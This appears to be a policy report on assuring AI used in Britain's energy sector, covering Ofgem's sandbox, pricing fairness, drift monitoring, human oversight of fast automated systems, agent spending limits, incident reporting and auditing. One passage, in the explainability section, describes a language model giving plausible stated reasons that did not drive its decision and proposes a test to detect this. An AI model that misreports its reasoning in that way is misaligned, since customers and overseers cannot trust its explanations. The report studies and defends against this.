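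The team finds another explanation for the £25. The model charges more to people it predicts will stay whatever the price, and disabled customers switch supplier less often. To fix this, the supplier would have to stop the model from using the likelihood of switching, or limit how far prices can differ between customers who cost the same to supply. Deleting disability from the data wouldn't help, because the model was never given that information. The supplier also has legal duties to treat customers fairly, and a small average gap is not enough by itself to meet them.

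Testers can also change one detail about a customer, such as the postcode, and see whether the price changes. This test is quick and needs no information about disability. But customers in different postcodes usually also have different houses and patterns of energy use, so a tool can pass this test and still produce unequal prices.

The supplier can make the full comparison only if it knows which customers are disabled, and often it doesn't. It could ask a sample of customers whether they are disabled, use the answers only for testing and keep them from the pricing team. Customers who answer may differ from those who don't, so the £25 would be an estimate.

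AI pricing tools at rival companies could end up keeping prices high for everyone, a problem that comparing customers with each other would not reveal. Ofgem wants an audit trail confirming that a company has tested its pricing and trading systems for potential breaches of competition law. The company could run its tool in a simulated market against copies of itself and several simple rivals, and check whether prices settle at a suspiciously high level. However, it would have to guess how its real competitors' tools behave, since asking them could itself break the law.

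### How far generative AI can be explained

Ofgem strengthened its guidance on explainability in 2026, but some doubt that companies using generative AI can follow it. *Can Ofgem Avoid Strangling Innovation in AI?*, an article published on a company's website while the technical sandbox was still a proposal, argues that the aim of explainability conflicts with the technology. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a company that builds on someone else's model may not know its training data or design. The article concludes that companies can only concentrate on controls, including their reasons for choosing generative AI, the limits they put on the system and how they check that it stays reliable.

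Ofgem wants explanations that suit the audience and the risk. The objection would be strong if Ofgem asked for an account of everything that happened inside the model, but it does not. As with the repayment plan, a customer who is refused a payment break mainly needs to know which facts counted against her.

Ofgem says people might want to know, among other things, which factors most influenced an AI's output and what the AI would have decided in other circumstances. A company can investigate both by changing the input and seeing how the output changes, even if the vendor keeps the model secret.

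Asking a language model for its reasons gives much weaker evidence, because it can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its decision. A supplier could test this. For example, its model might read letters from customers in debt, recommend who should get a payment break, and give a new baby as the reason in 200 cases. Testers would delete any mention of the baby from those letters and run them again. If the recommendation changed in only 70 cases, the explanation was at best incomplete in the other 130, and the supplier should not send such explanations to customers.

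It could also make the decision easy to explain by using the language model only to pull facts such as income and essential spending out of the letter, then applying a short written rule to those facts. Staff could explain the rule exactly and check the facts against the letter. But a simple rule may deal badly with unusual cases, so those should go to a person.

The article is therefore right that controls matter, but wrong that nothing else is left. It also expects companies to use generative AI mainly for internal work in the short term, because they can justify lighter governance there. It expects them to take customer-facing uses to Ofgem's sandbox. Starting with internal work makes sense for something like meeting notes, but an internal tool that fills in missing records about old transformers could do more damage than a chatbot that explains how to read a meter.

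### Ofgem's AI Technical Sandbox

In June, Ofgem approved a 12-month pilot called the AI Technical Sandbox. Companies would run their AI on realistic data, away from live energy systems and real customers, rather than only discussing it as they do in the AI Reg Lab. Ofgem has a separate Energy Regulation Sandbox for live trials that need some flexibility in the rules.

Ofgem first asked about an AI sandbox in July 2025 and received 35 responses. The vast majority were in favour, though some respondents doubted that the sector needed a sandbox on top of the existing schemes. Its January 2026 consultation drew 32 responses. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) reported strong support and kept most of the original design.

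Licensees, other market participants and operators of essential services can lead a project. Technology companies and universities can take part as partners, but a lead participant has to sponsor them and remain accountable. Some respondents wanted start-ups to be able to lead. Ofgem refused for the pilot, mainly because it wants clear accountability and access to operational data. This is reasonable for a first attempt, but a start-up first has to persuade an energy company to sponsor it.

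Taking part in the sandbox will be free, so places will be limited. Ofgem proposed to choose projects that could make a real difference to the sector, involve unclear rules, do something not currently possible in the live market, and have a practical test with clear measures of success. A supplier that wants to check an ordinary billing chatbot would probably not qualify. The sandbox is better suited to finding out what is possible and where the rules are unclear than to testing every company's product, and most companies will still have to do their own testing.

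Each trial is to have an ethics and safety review before and after the test, covering fairness, transparency, data protection, security and the results for consumers. A steering group chaired by Ofgem will oversee the projects, and its members must have no conflict of interest. Ofgem also plans to monitor the tests, set up a process for handling incidents and publish non-confidential findings so that participants don't gain an unfair advantage.

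Passing a test in the sandbox will not count as Ofgem's approval, and it does not show that a system complies with the rules or is ready to launch. Ofgem can still take enforcement action later. Companies might like more certainty, but a regulator would be in an awkward position if it approved an AI tool after twelve weeks of tests and the tool then harmed customers.

The usefulness of the tests will depend heavily on the data and simulations. The IET, a professional body for engineers, pointed out in its response to the 2025 call for input that technical testing needs suitable digital twin models. Ofgem will allow anonymised and synthetic data, and real operational data with suitable protections. Synthetic data is useful for rare events because a company can generate data on a thousand severe storms without waiting for them to happen. But if a company generates synthetic customer data from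 records that include very few people without smart meters, a tool could pass the test and still miss those people after launch.

### Energy UK's objections and the timetable

Energy UK welcomed Ofgem's work but thought the aims were too broad for companies to tell what the sandbox would focus on. It asked for a narrow focus, at least during the pilot. It also suggested that Ofgem could use the sandbox to steer companies towards areas such as decarbonisation, where AI might benefit customers.

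It also argued that 12 months was too long for a first pilot when AI changes so quickly. As one alternative, it proposed four 12-week pilots over the year, each on a different theme. Ofgem would learn lessons sooner and could correct its mistakes between pilots. Twelve weeks could be enough to test a chatbot on several thousand questions, but it would be tight for a project that has to agree access to network data, build a simulator and train operators first.

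Ofgem kept the 12-month period but plans to run shorter rounds of testing within it. This partly meets Energy UK's proposal, though Ofgem did not promise four rounds or a theme for each.

Energy UK complained that companies' lawyers and security teams could not agree to take part until they knew the technical specifications, where the data would go and how Ofgem would protect the companies' intellectual property. It also wanted definitions of "representative" and "real-world" data, which the consultation seemed to treat as the same. In its decision, Ofgem distinguished operational data from representative, anonymised and synthetic data, but left most of the other details to its guidance for participants.

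In January, Ofgem expected the pilot to be running by autumn 2026. Under the June timetable, applications would open in late autumn and the first tests would start in early 2027. Ofgem expects to publish the pilot's lessons by the end of 2027, so a supplier that wants to launch an AI tool before then will have to rely mostly on its own tests.

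## Monitoring a system in use and dealing with failures

A test before launch measures how an AI system performs under the test's conditions. The conditions in use will change, often without the company choosing to change them, so the company has to keep measuring the system while it is in use and be ready to act when the results get worse.

### Why a passed test goes out of date

One cause of failure is drift. Ofgem uses the data protection regulator's definition, in which the setting where an AI system works changes in unforeseen ways and its outputs become less accurate. For example, a demand model may be trained on data from the winters of 2021 to 2024, which contains few homes with heat pumps. As more homes install them, cold evenings will use more electricity than the model predicts, even though the software hasn't changed.

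A change in a data feed can do the same damage overnight. Suppose a weather service moves a station from a town centre to a nearby hill, where it is 2°C colder. The model would then predict too much heating, and a check for missing data would not detect the problem because a plausible temperature would still arrive every hour.

Vendors also update their products, so a supplier that tested a chatbot in March may be using a different model behind the same interface by June. Its contract can require notice of updates and time to test them, and Ofgem suggests that contracts may also cover incident reporting. But the vendor might consider a change too minor to mention. The supplier could check for unannounced changes by asking the chatbot the same 500 test questions every night. If the number of correct answers falls from 490 to 460, something has probably changed.

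Ofgem also lists staff's trust in an AI system among the things that can change over time. For example, control room operators might override 8% of an AI's recommendations in the first month and only 1% a year later. The AI may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking it. An engineer could find out which by reviewing a sample of the recommendations the operators accepted.

### Choosing what to measure

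A company should choose its measures based on the harm it wants to avoid. For systems that run equipment or trade energy, Frontier Economics suggests tracking forecast error under different conditions, breaches of limits, near misses, how often staff override the AI and whether the fallback works. For a customer service tool, it suggests tracking misleading advice, unresolved contacts, successful handovers to a person and differences between groups of customers.

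Convenient measures can be misleading. If chatbot conversations get shorter, customers may be getting faster answers or giving up sooner. A supplier could phone 100 recent users a month and ask whether they solved their problem.

Some outcomes also take years to appear. A company can't wait ten years to find out whether a transformer lasted as long as the AI predicted, but it could inspect 50 transformers a year and check whether their condition matches the predictions so far.

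### A worked example: an alarm for demand forecasts

A hypothetical system operator forecasts electricity demand a day ahead. In a normal week, its average error is 2.0% of demand. The weekly figure varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The operator sets an alarm to sound when the weekly figure reaches 2.6%, three standard deviations above normal. If demand is 30,000 MW, the normal error is 600 MW and the alarm threshold is 780 MW.

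Electric cars and heat pumps then begin to add 0.1 points a week to the error, so the average reaches the limit after six weeks. Chance variation may make the alarm sound a little earlier or later, but there is about a 74% chance that it will sound by the end of week six. By then, the typical error has grown by 180 MW, and the operator may have to pay more power stations to stand ready.

A lower limit would give an earlier warning but more false alarms.

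| Alarm limit | Error at the limit | False alarms when nothing is wrong | Average error reaches the limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (two standard deviations) | 720 MW | About one a year | Four weeks |
| 2.6% (three) | 780 MW | About one in 14 years | Six weeks |
| 2.8% (four) | 840 MW | About one in 600 years | Eight weeks |

These rates apply if the errors follow a bell curve and each week's errors are independent of the last week's. In practice, one heatwave can make forecasts inaccurate for two weeks in a row, so false alarms would be more common than the table shows.

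With the lowest limit, a single model would raise about one false alarm a year, which is manageable. A company with 100 models would get about 118 a year, and its staff would soon learn to ignore them. The middle limit would reduce that to about seven. The operator could also use two limits. At 2.4%, an analyst would spend an hour looking for a cause, and at 2.6% the model's owner would have to decide whether to keep using it.

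Monitoring the affected hours separately can help more than moving the limit. Suppose all the extra error comes from cars charging between midnight and 6 a.m. Those hours are a quarter of the day, so the error within them rises by 0.4 points a week. Even if the night-time error is normally twice as variable as the weekly average, it would reach its three-deviation limit after three weeks instead of six. The direction of the errors is another clue, because new electric cars make the model underestimate demand night after night, whereas ordinary errors include both overestimates and underestimates.

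It is also safer for the operator to set the baseline for normal error when the model passes its tests, and to change it only after a review. If the operator recalculated the baseline every week from the previous four weeks, it would rise along with the drift. The latest week's error would typically be only 0.25 points above the baseline, however bad the forecasts became, and the alarm would usually not go off.

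### Forecast errors at NESO in 2026

An alarm for forecast errors needs a different baseline for each season, because an error that is normal in one month can be unusually large in another. According to NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), the national system operator's day-ahead demand forecasts were wrong by 813 MW on average that July. This was 55% above the five-year average for July (525 MW), but equal to the average for March over the previous five years.

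In January, NESO reported an error of 662 MW, which was about normal for the month. From April to July, the average was 805 MW, compared with a five-year average of 608 MW. The consultancy blog Watt-Logic (2026) calculated an average of 800 MW for 2026 and a largest single error of 5.5 GW. It also noted that half-hourly averages could significantly understate the error at a given moment.

NESO gave several causes of its forecast errors in July, of which solar power had the largest influence. The new solar models worked well under clear or overcast skies but needed improvement for changing conditions. NESO's older forecasting tools also had many technical problems, largely because it was moving its IT services to a separate system. On 5 July, when solar errors and IT problems coincided, the average error was 1,601 MW.

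This is a documented failure of automated forecasting, though only partly one of AI. NESO was still rebuilding its national demand models with machine learning, and the IT move had delayed that work too. Its account comes from a routine performance report rather than an investigation, and does not show how much each cause contributed to the month's error. The case is still useful because the weather and the IT around the models contributed to the error, as well as the models themselves. NESO's wind forecasts were better than usual in the same month, with an error of 3.2% against a five-year average of 4.3%, so a combined score for all its forecasts could have hidden the problem.

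AI has also improved NESO's forecasts. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) cites an independent review which found that the start-up Open Climate Fix had halved NESO's solar forecasting errors, saving £30 million a year in reserve costs. This is compatible with large errors in July, because the size of an error in megawatts also depends on solar output. A 10% error on 8 GW and a 5% error on 16 GW are both 800 MW.

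### Who acts, and what they fall back on

An alarm doesn't help if it goes to a shared inbox that nobody reads at weekends. For each shift, the company should name a person who can stop using the model without first asking a committee, and a deputy for when that person is ill. It should also decide in advance how quickly each alarm needs a response. A day may be fine for a weekly planning forecast, but a battery controller needs an automatic response.

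The person also needs an alternative to switch to. The system operator in the example might have kept its old forecasting method, but if that method now has an error of 3.0%, switching to it when the AI's error is 2.6% would make the forecasts worse. The operator would do better to keep the AI, add a temporary correction for overnight demand and retrain the model on recent data. It can make this choice only if it runs the old method alongside the AI and compares their errors.

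Fallback tools also deteriorate over time. NESO's older tools broke down when the IT around them changed, even though they were in normal use. A tool that nobody has opened for two years is probably in worse condition. The company should occasionally run a real shift on the fallback, which also lets staff practise using it.

After a failure, the company should record which version of the system was running, what data it received, who was affected, and how long it took to notice and respond. It should also record near misses. If an AI sends a command to discharge a battery below its safe level and a separate protection system blocks it, nobody is harmed, but the company has learned that the AI can give a dangerous instruction.

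Before the system goes back into use, it should pass its original tests again, along with a new test based on the failure. Retraining on recent months can fix the overnight forecasts but make the model worse at predicting a cold snap if those months had none.

Frontier Economics distinguishes monitoring, which checks whether the system works as expected, from review, in which the company decides whether to keep using it in this way. The demand model's error might stay at 2.0% for years while a rival product reaches 1.2%. Monitoring would raise no alarm, but the company should consider retiring the old model. Retirement also means removing the model's access to data and equipment, since a forgotten system with a working password is a security risk.

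### Human oversight when decisions take seconds

Suppose an AI controls a group of batteries and makes a decision every four seconds, or 900 an hour. An operator who needs 30 seconds to check each decision properly and takes no breaks can check at most 120 an hour, or 13% of them.

The operator can still check a random sample of decisions, investigate unusual ones, watch for slow changes in behaviour and shut the system down. Engineers should build the AI's limits into separate equipment that it cannot override.

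A stop button cannot prevent damage that happens faster than an operator can react. If a bad command can damage a battery in ten seconds and the operator needs 45 seconds to notice and react, the automatic protection has to prevent the damage. The operator may still be able to use the button to stop the same fault from damaging the next battery.

People are also a poor fallback when they are already overloaded. During a heatwave in June 2026, the frequency of the British grid fell below its normal operating limits several times, and Britain needed emergency help from neighbouring countries. A law firm investigated NESO after whistleblowers complained. It found high levels of stress in the control room, according to UA.News' *Inquiry finds cultural and control problems at Britain's Neso*, which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The firm found no evidence of improper influence on the operators'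 decisions. Ofgem is due to publish its own findings by 31 March 2027.

Nobody in that account has blamed AI for these events. But a plan that relies on control room staff to take over from a failing AI should allow for the possibility that it may fail on such a day, when unusual weather makes its forecasts worse and the staff busier. A company that tests its fallback on a quiet day will learn little about how it would work under those conditions.

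### AI agents that act without approval

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, which gives it more chances to go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a 20-step task about 82%. An agent may correct some of its mistakes, but it may also build on an early one. That risk is another reason to keep a record of each step.

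An agent's actions should be limited in total as well as individually. A supplier might let an agent make refunds of up to £50 without approval. If a fault made it issue 2,000 refunds of £50 overnight, the supplier would lose £100,000 even though each refund was within the limit. The supplier should therefore also set a limit on total refunds, for example £2,000 a day, after which the agent has to stop and ask for approval.

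Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If a supplier shuts one down after it has cancelled a customer's old tariff but before it has set up the new one, the customer has no agreed tariff. The supplier needs a list of unfinished tasks and people who can complete or reverse them, which takes much more preparation than switching back to an old forecasting model.

Some agents can also send instructions to physical equipment. In September 2026, Lucy Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, an independent review led by the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, recommended clear governance for increasing autonomy. techUK wants legal, risk and technical teams to develop a common language for agentic AI, and asks the government and regulators to develop criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards. Agreed criteria would help because one company could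 currently treat an agent that reschedules maintenance as office software while another treats it as part of the network.

NESO's Grand Optimiser project, which aims to improve how NESO directs power plants and batteries, shows where control rooms may be heading. Xinhua describes a plan for several digital models to work together over different timescales. When models pass results to one another, their combined instruction can be wrong even if each model stays within its own limits. For example, one model might treat a battery as available at 6 p.m. after another has already committed it. Someone has to monitor the combined result, which the owner of a single model may not be able to see.

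### Failures that spread

Companies that use the same vendor can suffer the same failure on the same day. Suppose 12 energy suppliers use one chatbot, and an update makes it give wrong advice to 40 prepayment customers a month at each of them. Each supplier may see its 40 mistakes as normal variation, but together they affect 480 households a month. Frontier Economics thinks Ofgem may be better placed than any single company to notice such patterns. That is probably right, but Ofgem can only notice them if companies send it comparable information.

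A company's backup can also fail at the same time as its AI if both depend on the same data or service. Ofgem suggests using independent systems to detect drift, such as a different type of AI, a digital twin or conventional software. Suppose an AI and its backup each fail 1% of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail at once 0.01% of the time. But if a fifth of each system's failures come from a weather feed they share, both will fail at once about 0.2% of the time, which is 20 times as often. Buying the backup from another vendor does not help if it uses the same feed or cloud service.

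Automated systems can also trigger one another. If many batteries discharge when the price rises, the price falls, they all stop, and the price rises again. Each controller's response is reasonable on its own, but together they make the price and the flow of power swing. Small random delays or different thresholds can break this cycle, though a company acting alone may have little reason to accept a delay that costs it money.

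Even a simple fault can cause disruption elsewhere. In 2025, a fire at the North Hyde substation led to the closure of Heathrow Airport. Power returned within hours, but the disruption to flights lasted for days, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Reshaping Cyber Regulation in Downstream Gas and Electricity* (2026). The fire was not an attack or an AI failure, but it shows that a company that measures only its own repair time can greatly underestimate the harm to others.

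### Who has to hear about a failure

No single reporting duty covers all AI failures in the energy sector. Companies must report some failures because of their consequences, whether or not AI caused them.

| Rules | What a company has to report | An AI failure that is not an attack |
|---|---|---|
| NIS Regulations | An incident that significantly disrupts an essential service | Possibly, if computer systems or data fail; probably not if they work and the model is simply wrong |
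| Data protection law | A breach of security affecting personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Yes, if an agent emails bills to strangers; no, if it only calculates a repayment badly |
| Health and safety law | Work-related deaths, certain injuries and listed dangerous events | Yes, if it causes one of these |
| Electricity safety rules | Large power cuts | Yes, if the power cut is large enough |
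| Supply licence | Matters likely to cause significant harm to household customers | Probably, if the harm is serious and the supplier knows about it |

Under the NIS Regulations, an operator must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident, although the government's cyber reforms may change the details. Data protection law also sets a 72-hour limit. The NIS definition of an incident covers more than attacks, so a faulty update that shuts down a control system could count. A demand model whose forecast error drifts from 2.0% to 2.6% would probably not, because the computers and data are working normally and no essential service has stopped.

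The regulations also cover only operators above their thresholds and, as the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero explains, others that regulators designate because of their significance. A small battery operator may therefore have no duty under these rules to report an AI failure, even if 50 similar companies use the same software.

The biggest gap in reporting is probably near misses. When a protection system blocks an AI's dangerous command, there may be no injury, power cut or lost data, so the company may not have to report it. But another company with the same AI and weaker protection would badly want to know. Slow failures, such as a tool that overlooks vulnerable customers for months, may also never be recognised as incidents to report.

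techUK wants regulators to build AI into existing incident-reporting frameworks instead of creating new ones. This has a practical advantage, because on the first morning a company may not know whether it has an AI fault, a broken sensor or an attacker. One report is better than three forms for three regulators. But adding a box marked "AI involved" to existing forms would not capture near misses that fall below the reporting thresholds. Ofgem could invite companies to report those voluntarily, with the vendor and model version, and share the lessons without naming the company. Companies would be more willing to take part if they knew how Ofgem might use such a report in an enforcement case.

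## Who should check: company staff, internal auditors or outside assurers

The people who run an AI system are usually the first to know when something is wrong with it, but they may have the most to lose by reporting it. An energy company can add checks by its risk staff, its internal auditors or an outside firm. These reviewers have less to lose by reporting a problem, but they know less about the system.

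| Who checks | Independence | Access and expertise | Cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team that runs the system | Low, because managers may judge the team on the system's success | Sees the system every day and knows the equipment | Low | Routine tests and monitoring |
| Risk and compliance staff | Moderate, because they may have helped to design the controls | Can compare systems across the company, but may know the rules better than the models | Moderate | Challenging risk ratings and test plans |
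| Internal audit | High for company employees, because it reports to the board's audit committee | Can ask for any record, but may need help with technical questions | Moderate, though it can do only a few audits a year | Finding out whether controls work in practice |
| An outside tester, auditor or certifier | Potentially high, though the company or vendor usually pays | Has specialist skills, but sees only what the contract allows | High | Dangerous systems, missing skills, or results that outsiders need to trust |

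A hypothetical network company uses AI to look for defects in the 50,000 photographs its drones take of its overhead lines each year. Engineers examine the 2,000 photographs that the AI flags.

The team that runs the AI knows that low sun makes cracked insulators hard to see, and it can repeat a test in an afternoon. The team correctly reports that 90% of the photographs the AI flags show a real defect. But nobody checks the other 48,000 photographs for defects the AI missed, and a manager who has promised to halve the cost of inspections has little reason to suggest doing so.

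A member of the risk staff who reads the test plan should ask about those 48,000. In response, the team agrees to have an engineer check 500 unflagged photographs every quarter. A year later, an internal auditor finds that the checks were done in only one quarter because storm repairs took priority in the others. The auditor didn't need to understand neural networks to discover this, and the project manager can't keep the finding from the audit committee.

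In the one quarter when the engineer did the check, five of the 500 photographs showed a defect. This suggests that the AI overlooks about 480 defective photographs a year, though the true number could easily be between 160 and 1,100. The company might now pay an outside tester to get a better estimate and find out which defects the AI misses.

The company should be careful to hire the right kind of outsider. A tester measures how well the AI performs, an auditor checks evidence or procedures against agreed criteria, and a certifier issues a certificate to an organisation or product that meets a standard. An auditor could truthfully report that the company follows its inspection policy without looking at any photographs.

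An outside firm that wants more work may avoid upsetting the client that pays it. It is therefore better if the audit committee, rather than the project team, chooses the firm, and the committee should receive the full report. Small companies often have no internal auditors or audit committee. Two small battery operators could instead review each other's safety controls, as long as they don't exchange information about prices.

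### The internal auditors' case

The Chartered IIA wants Ofgem to recognise internal audit explicitly in any guidance on AI assurance. Before it replied to Ofgem's June call for input, it held a roundtable with internal audit leaders and audit committee members from the energy sector.

Participants described very different levels of maturity. Some companies had AI policies, governance committees and registers of their AI systems. Some were also exploring continuous monitoring and process mining, in which software uses computer logs to trace how people actually carry out a task. Others were still trying to work out where they used AI and how to include it in their audit plans.

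Unapproved "shadow AI" and AI inside other companies' products were common problems. The institute warns that organisations may rely on a control without realising that AI has influenced it. For example, an auditor might submit three fake invoices to test software that blocks suspicious ones. That could be enough if the software follows a fixed rule, but the auditor would learn very little if the vendor had replaced the rule with an AI model.

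The institute gives no figures for how many people attended or how many companies had each problem. But internal auditors have little reason to say falsely that they don't know where their companies use AI, so this finding is fairly credible.

The institute asks Ofgem for practical examples of sufficient evidence, rather than detailed rules, and for a clear division of work between managers, risk staff and internal auditors. It also wants Ofgem to help with AI from outside suppliers and to encourage companies to keep track of where they use AI. It asks Ofgem not to imply that external assurance is the default or the only credible kind.

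Its members would gain work and influence from guidance that gave internal audit a larger role. Still, it was reasonable to raise the subject, because none of Ofgem's 26 questions in June named internal audit, although one asked about in-house approaches. Internal auditors also have long experience with cyber security, data and suppliers, and a board needs somebody to combine the results from all these areas.

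The argument is much weaker for technical questions. The institute accepts that internal auditors should not duplicate the technical validation of models and may need outside specialists. In the drone example, an internal auditor is the right person to find out whether engineers did their quarterly checks, but probably not to work out why the AI misses cracked insulators. Ofgem could avoid much of the dispute over internal and external assurance by explaining which questions each type of assurer can answer.

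Internal auditors also use AI in their own work. If they use a language model to review a chatbot's conversations, and the chatbot runs on the same model, both may make the same mistake, so a person should also read a sample of the conversations.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. In June, Ofgem described it as a structured and auditable framework that may help organisations demonstrate responsible practices.

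To certify a company, auditors read its documents and then visit to see whether staff follow them. They check, for example, whether the company makes particular people responsible for AI, assesses AI's risks and effects on people, trains its staff and corrects problems. They usually interview employees and look at a sample of records. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

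Meeting the standard does not prove that a given model works. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so the network company could set a target of missing no more than 40% of defects, measure the result every month and keep excellent records. It might well meet the standard even if its AI missed a third of the cracked insulators. The auditors may also have sampled other AI systems instead of this one, and the vendor could release a new version a week after their visit.

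Buyers should also read the scope of a vendor's certificate. It may cover a team in London that develops billing software but not the team elsewhere that built the drone model. The issuer also matters. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, assesses the organisations that certify others and has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

The certificate is still useful. A small energy supplier can't send its own staff to inspect every vendor's offices, and a vendor with a well-run management system is more likely to know which version of its model a customer has and whom to call when it fails. But the supplier also needs test results for the product it is buying.

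ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on identifying, assessing and managing AI risks. It does not contain requirements for certification, so buyers have reason to question a vendor that advertises an "ISO/IEC 23894 certificate". The network company could use this guidance to work out how low sun might affect its drone inspections, and use ISO/IEC 42001 to make sure somebody does similar work for all its AI systems.

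### The market for outside assurance

The government's plan for this market, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), includes a skills framework, proposals for certification and a fund for innovation in assurance.

The roadmap focuses on independent companies rather than companies' internal checks, according to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* (2025). Ofgem summarised the roadmap as encouraging both. The focus on outside firms helps explain why internal auditors worry about being overlooked.

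Firms already sell AI assurance in the UK, but questions remain about what good quality looks like, according to *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. A company that hires a boiler inspector can rely on long-established qualifications and methods, but two AI assurers might test the same chatbot differently and reach opposite conclusions, and the buyer may not know which to believe.

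The government's fund was only opening for applications a year after the roadmap, according to techUK's *One year on*. The National Physical Laboratory has launched a Centre for AI Measurement to improve the science behind such tests. Better measurement could make results from different testers easier to compare, but developing methods for something as specialised as a battery controller will take time.

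Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) found in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that several factors limit both the supply of AI assurance and the demand for it. Their study is not about energy, but energy companies could have a similar problem. If few of them pay for outside tests of the AI used in energy networks, few assurers will learn how those networks work, and the companies will have good reason to doubt that the tests are worth the money.

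A company can test an assurer before relying on it. The network company could give two firms an old version of its drone model with ten known faults, and ask each to spend a week looking for them. If one firm finds eight faults and the other finds two, the company learns more about their ability than it would from their marketing material. Such a test is too expensive for a routine purchase, but may be worthwhile before a large contract.

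### Buying the evidence along with the AI

In its December 2026 paper on critical national infrastructure, techUK calls on government and regulators to recognise that procurement staff make decisions about AI governance, and to invest in their knowledge of AI. This makes sense, since a buyer who treats AI as a routine purchase may negotiate a good price without asking for the test results.

techUK represents technology companies, including the software company Alteryx. Many technology companies sell AI, and some could sell assurance. techUK also leads the industry advisory group of the national AI assurance consortium, as it announced in techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. The paper draws on interviews with techUK's members, as well as on a roundtable and a conference that it held with the research institute RAND Europe. Its proposal for reusable evidence would save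 vendors from answering the same questions for every customer, though buyers could benefit too.

If ten network companies each paid £50,000 to test the same drone model fully, they would spend £500,000 in total. If they shared one thorough test for £80,000 and each spent another £15,000 testing the model with its own photographs and equipment, the total would be £230,000, less than half as much.

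However, if the shared test included no photographs taken in low sun, all ten companies could miss the same weakness. A vendor could also commission three tests and show buyers only the best result. The companies can reduce both risks by choosing the tester together and agreeing that each will see the full results, including the list of conditions the tester did not cover.

Buyers can easily confuse even honest evidence with advertising. In March 2026, techUK held a workshop for vendors, buyers, lawyers and others on how to separate meaningful evidence from marketing language. A marketing line such as "Trusted by 30 utilities" is far less useful to a buyer than a statement that version 4.2 missed 6% of the cracked insulators in 5,000 photographs of British lines, with the test date and the names of those who ran the test and paid for it.

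The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* offers one way to organise this information. It proposes a "system card", a template that government and industry jointly fill in with evidence that a system is safe to use. It also recommends contract clauses that require suppliers to share information, and continued checks after launch. An energy company could adapt the template without being as secretive as an intelligence agency.

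The contract should also let the company test the product itself and show the evidence to its auditors and Ofgem. A large vendor may refuse to change its standard terms for an energy supplier with 20,000 customers. A trade association could draft one set of questions for all its members to send, because the vendor would find it harder to refuse most of the market.

Insurers put some outside pressure on companies. According to techUK, they are taking assurance practices into account when deciding on cover. An insurer that charged less for well-tested AI would give companies a reason to test more than the regulator asks. But insurers care mainly about losses they have to pay for, and a vulnerable customer overlooked by an AI tool may never make a claim.

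techUK also wants companies to move from one-off assessments to continuous assurance. For bought AI, this means that the vendor's duty to provide evidence should last as long as the contract, and not end when the customer signs.

### Whether Ofgem can judge the evidence

Good evidence is of little use if Ofgem can't tell it from bad evidence. In July 2026 the Department for Business and Trade (DBT) launched an independent review of Ofgem's skills. DBT's *Ofgem skills and capability review* (2026) was to cover how Ofgem responds to developments in AI and how it can use outside experts, for example through secondments and partnerships.

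Ofgem responded in November. Its chief executive, Tim Jarvis, welcomed the reviewers' recognition of its expertise and accepted that the regulator needed to change. Ofgem promised to consider the recommendations, including the call for more specialists, and decide how to act on them, but did not commit to hiring a specific number.

Ofgem may find it as hard to keep specialists as to find them. Some firms complained of high staff turnover, according to the *Ofgem review final report* by the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero (DESNZ). Regulated companies have their own reasons to criticise the regulator, but turnover would be a problem because Ofgem has to start again if an engineer spends a year learning how one company's battery controller works and then leaves. DESNZ has promised that Ofgem will develop a workforce plan and strengthen its technical expertise.

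According to DESNZ's *A review of Ofgem call for evidence summary of responses*, some respondents to the government's review wanted Ofgem to use more data and real-time information. Doing so would require even more specialists than reading reports does.

Even reading what companies submit could take Ofgem a lot of time. If 100 companies each sent 60 pages on each of five AI systems, Ofgem would receive 30,000 pages. One person reading 15 pages an hour would need 2,000 hours, more than a working year, to read them once, and many of the systems would have changed by then.

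Ofgem would probably learn more by asking for short summaries and examining a few cases closely. It could pick ten systems, obtain the raw test results and repeat the calculations. It could also ask a company to run a new test while Ofgem's staff watched. If companies didn't know which systems Ofgem would choose, they would have a reason to keep good evidence for all of them.

Ofgem can probably already judge whether a company set a sensible target, tested the system on relevant cases and acted on the results. It is much less clear whether Ofgem could find a subtle error in a simulation of 500 batteries. It may need to hire outside experts for that, and they should disclose their other clients, because a consultancy could also be advising the company that built the simulation. The AI Technical Sandbox may help in the longer term by giving Ofgem's staff more direct experience of such tests.

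### What boards, Ofgem and customers need to know

Boards don't have time to read every test report. The Chartered IIA recommends clear, concise reports on where the company uses AI, which uses carry the most risk, what the checks found and what managers are doing about any problems. Participants in its roundtable said boards' understanding of AI risk was still developing, so directors may also need training. Directors should know the limits of the AI's results and which important risks nobody has checked.

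A useful report to the board on the drone system would state that the AI probably misses about one in five photographs that show a defect, though the figure could be anywhere from 8% to 38%. It should also state that engineers skipped three of the four quarterly checks, and that more inspections would cost £90,000 a year. This would give the directors enough information to make a decision, which a green box marked "AI inspection: on track" would not.

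Ofgem needs more detail, at least for high-risk systems. The company should be able to show which version it tested, what it counted as success, how it chose the photographs, who ran the tests and who paid for them. It should also report the tests that went badly. The common language that Frontier Economics proposes would help. Without it, one company might report a "95% success rate" to mean that 95% of its system's flags are correct, while another might mean that its system finds 95% of defects.

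Customers rarely need these figures. As in the repayment example, they mainly need an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. After a failure, affected customers need to know what went wrong, whether they are owed money and whether they have to do anything. An "AI assured" badge on the bill would give them none of this information, and might discourage them from challenging a mistake. Advice charities may want more detail, such as error rates for different groups.

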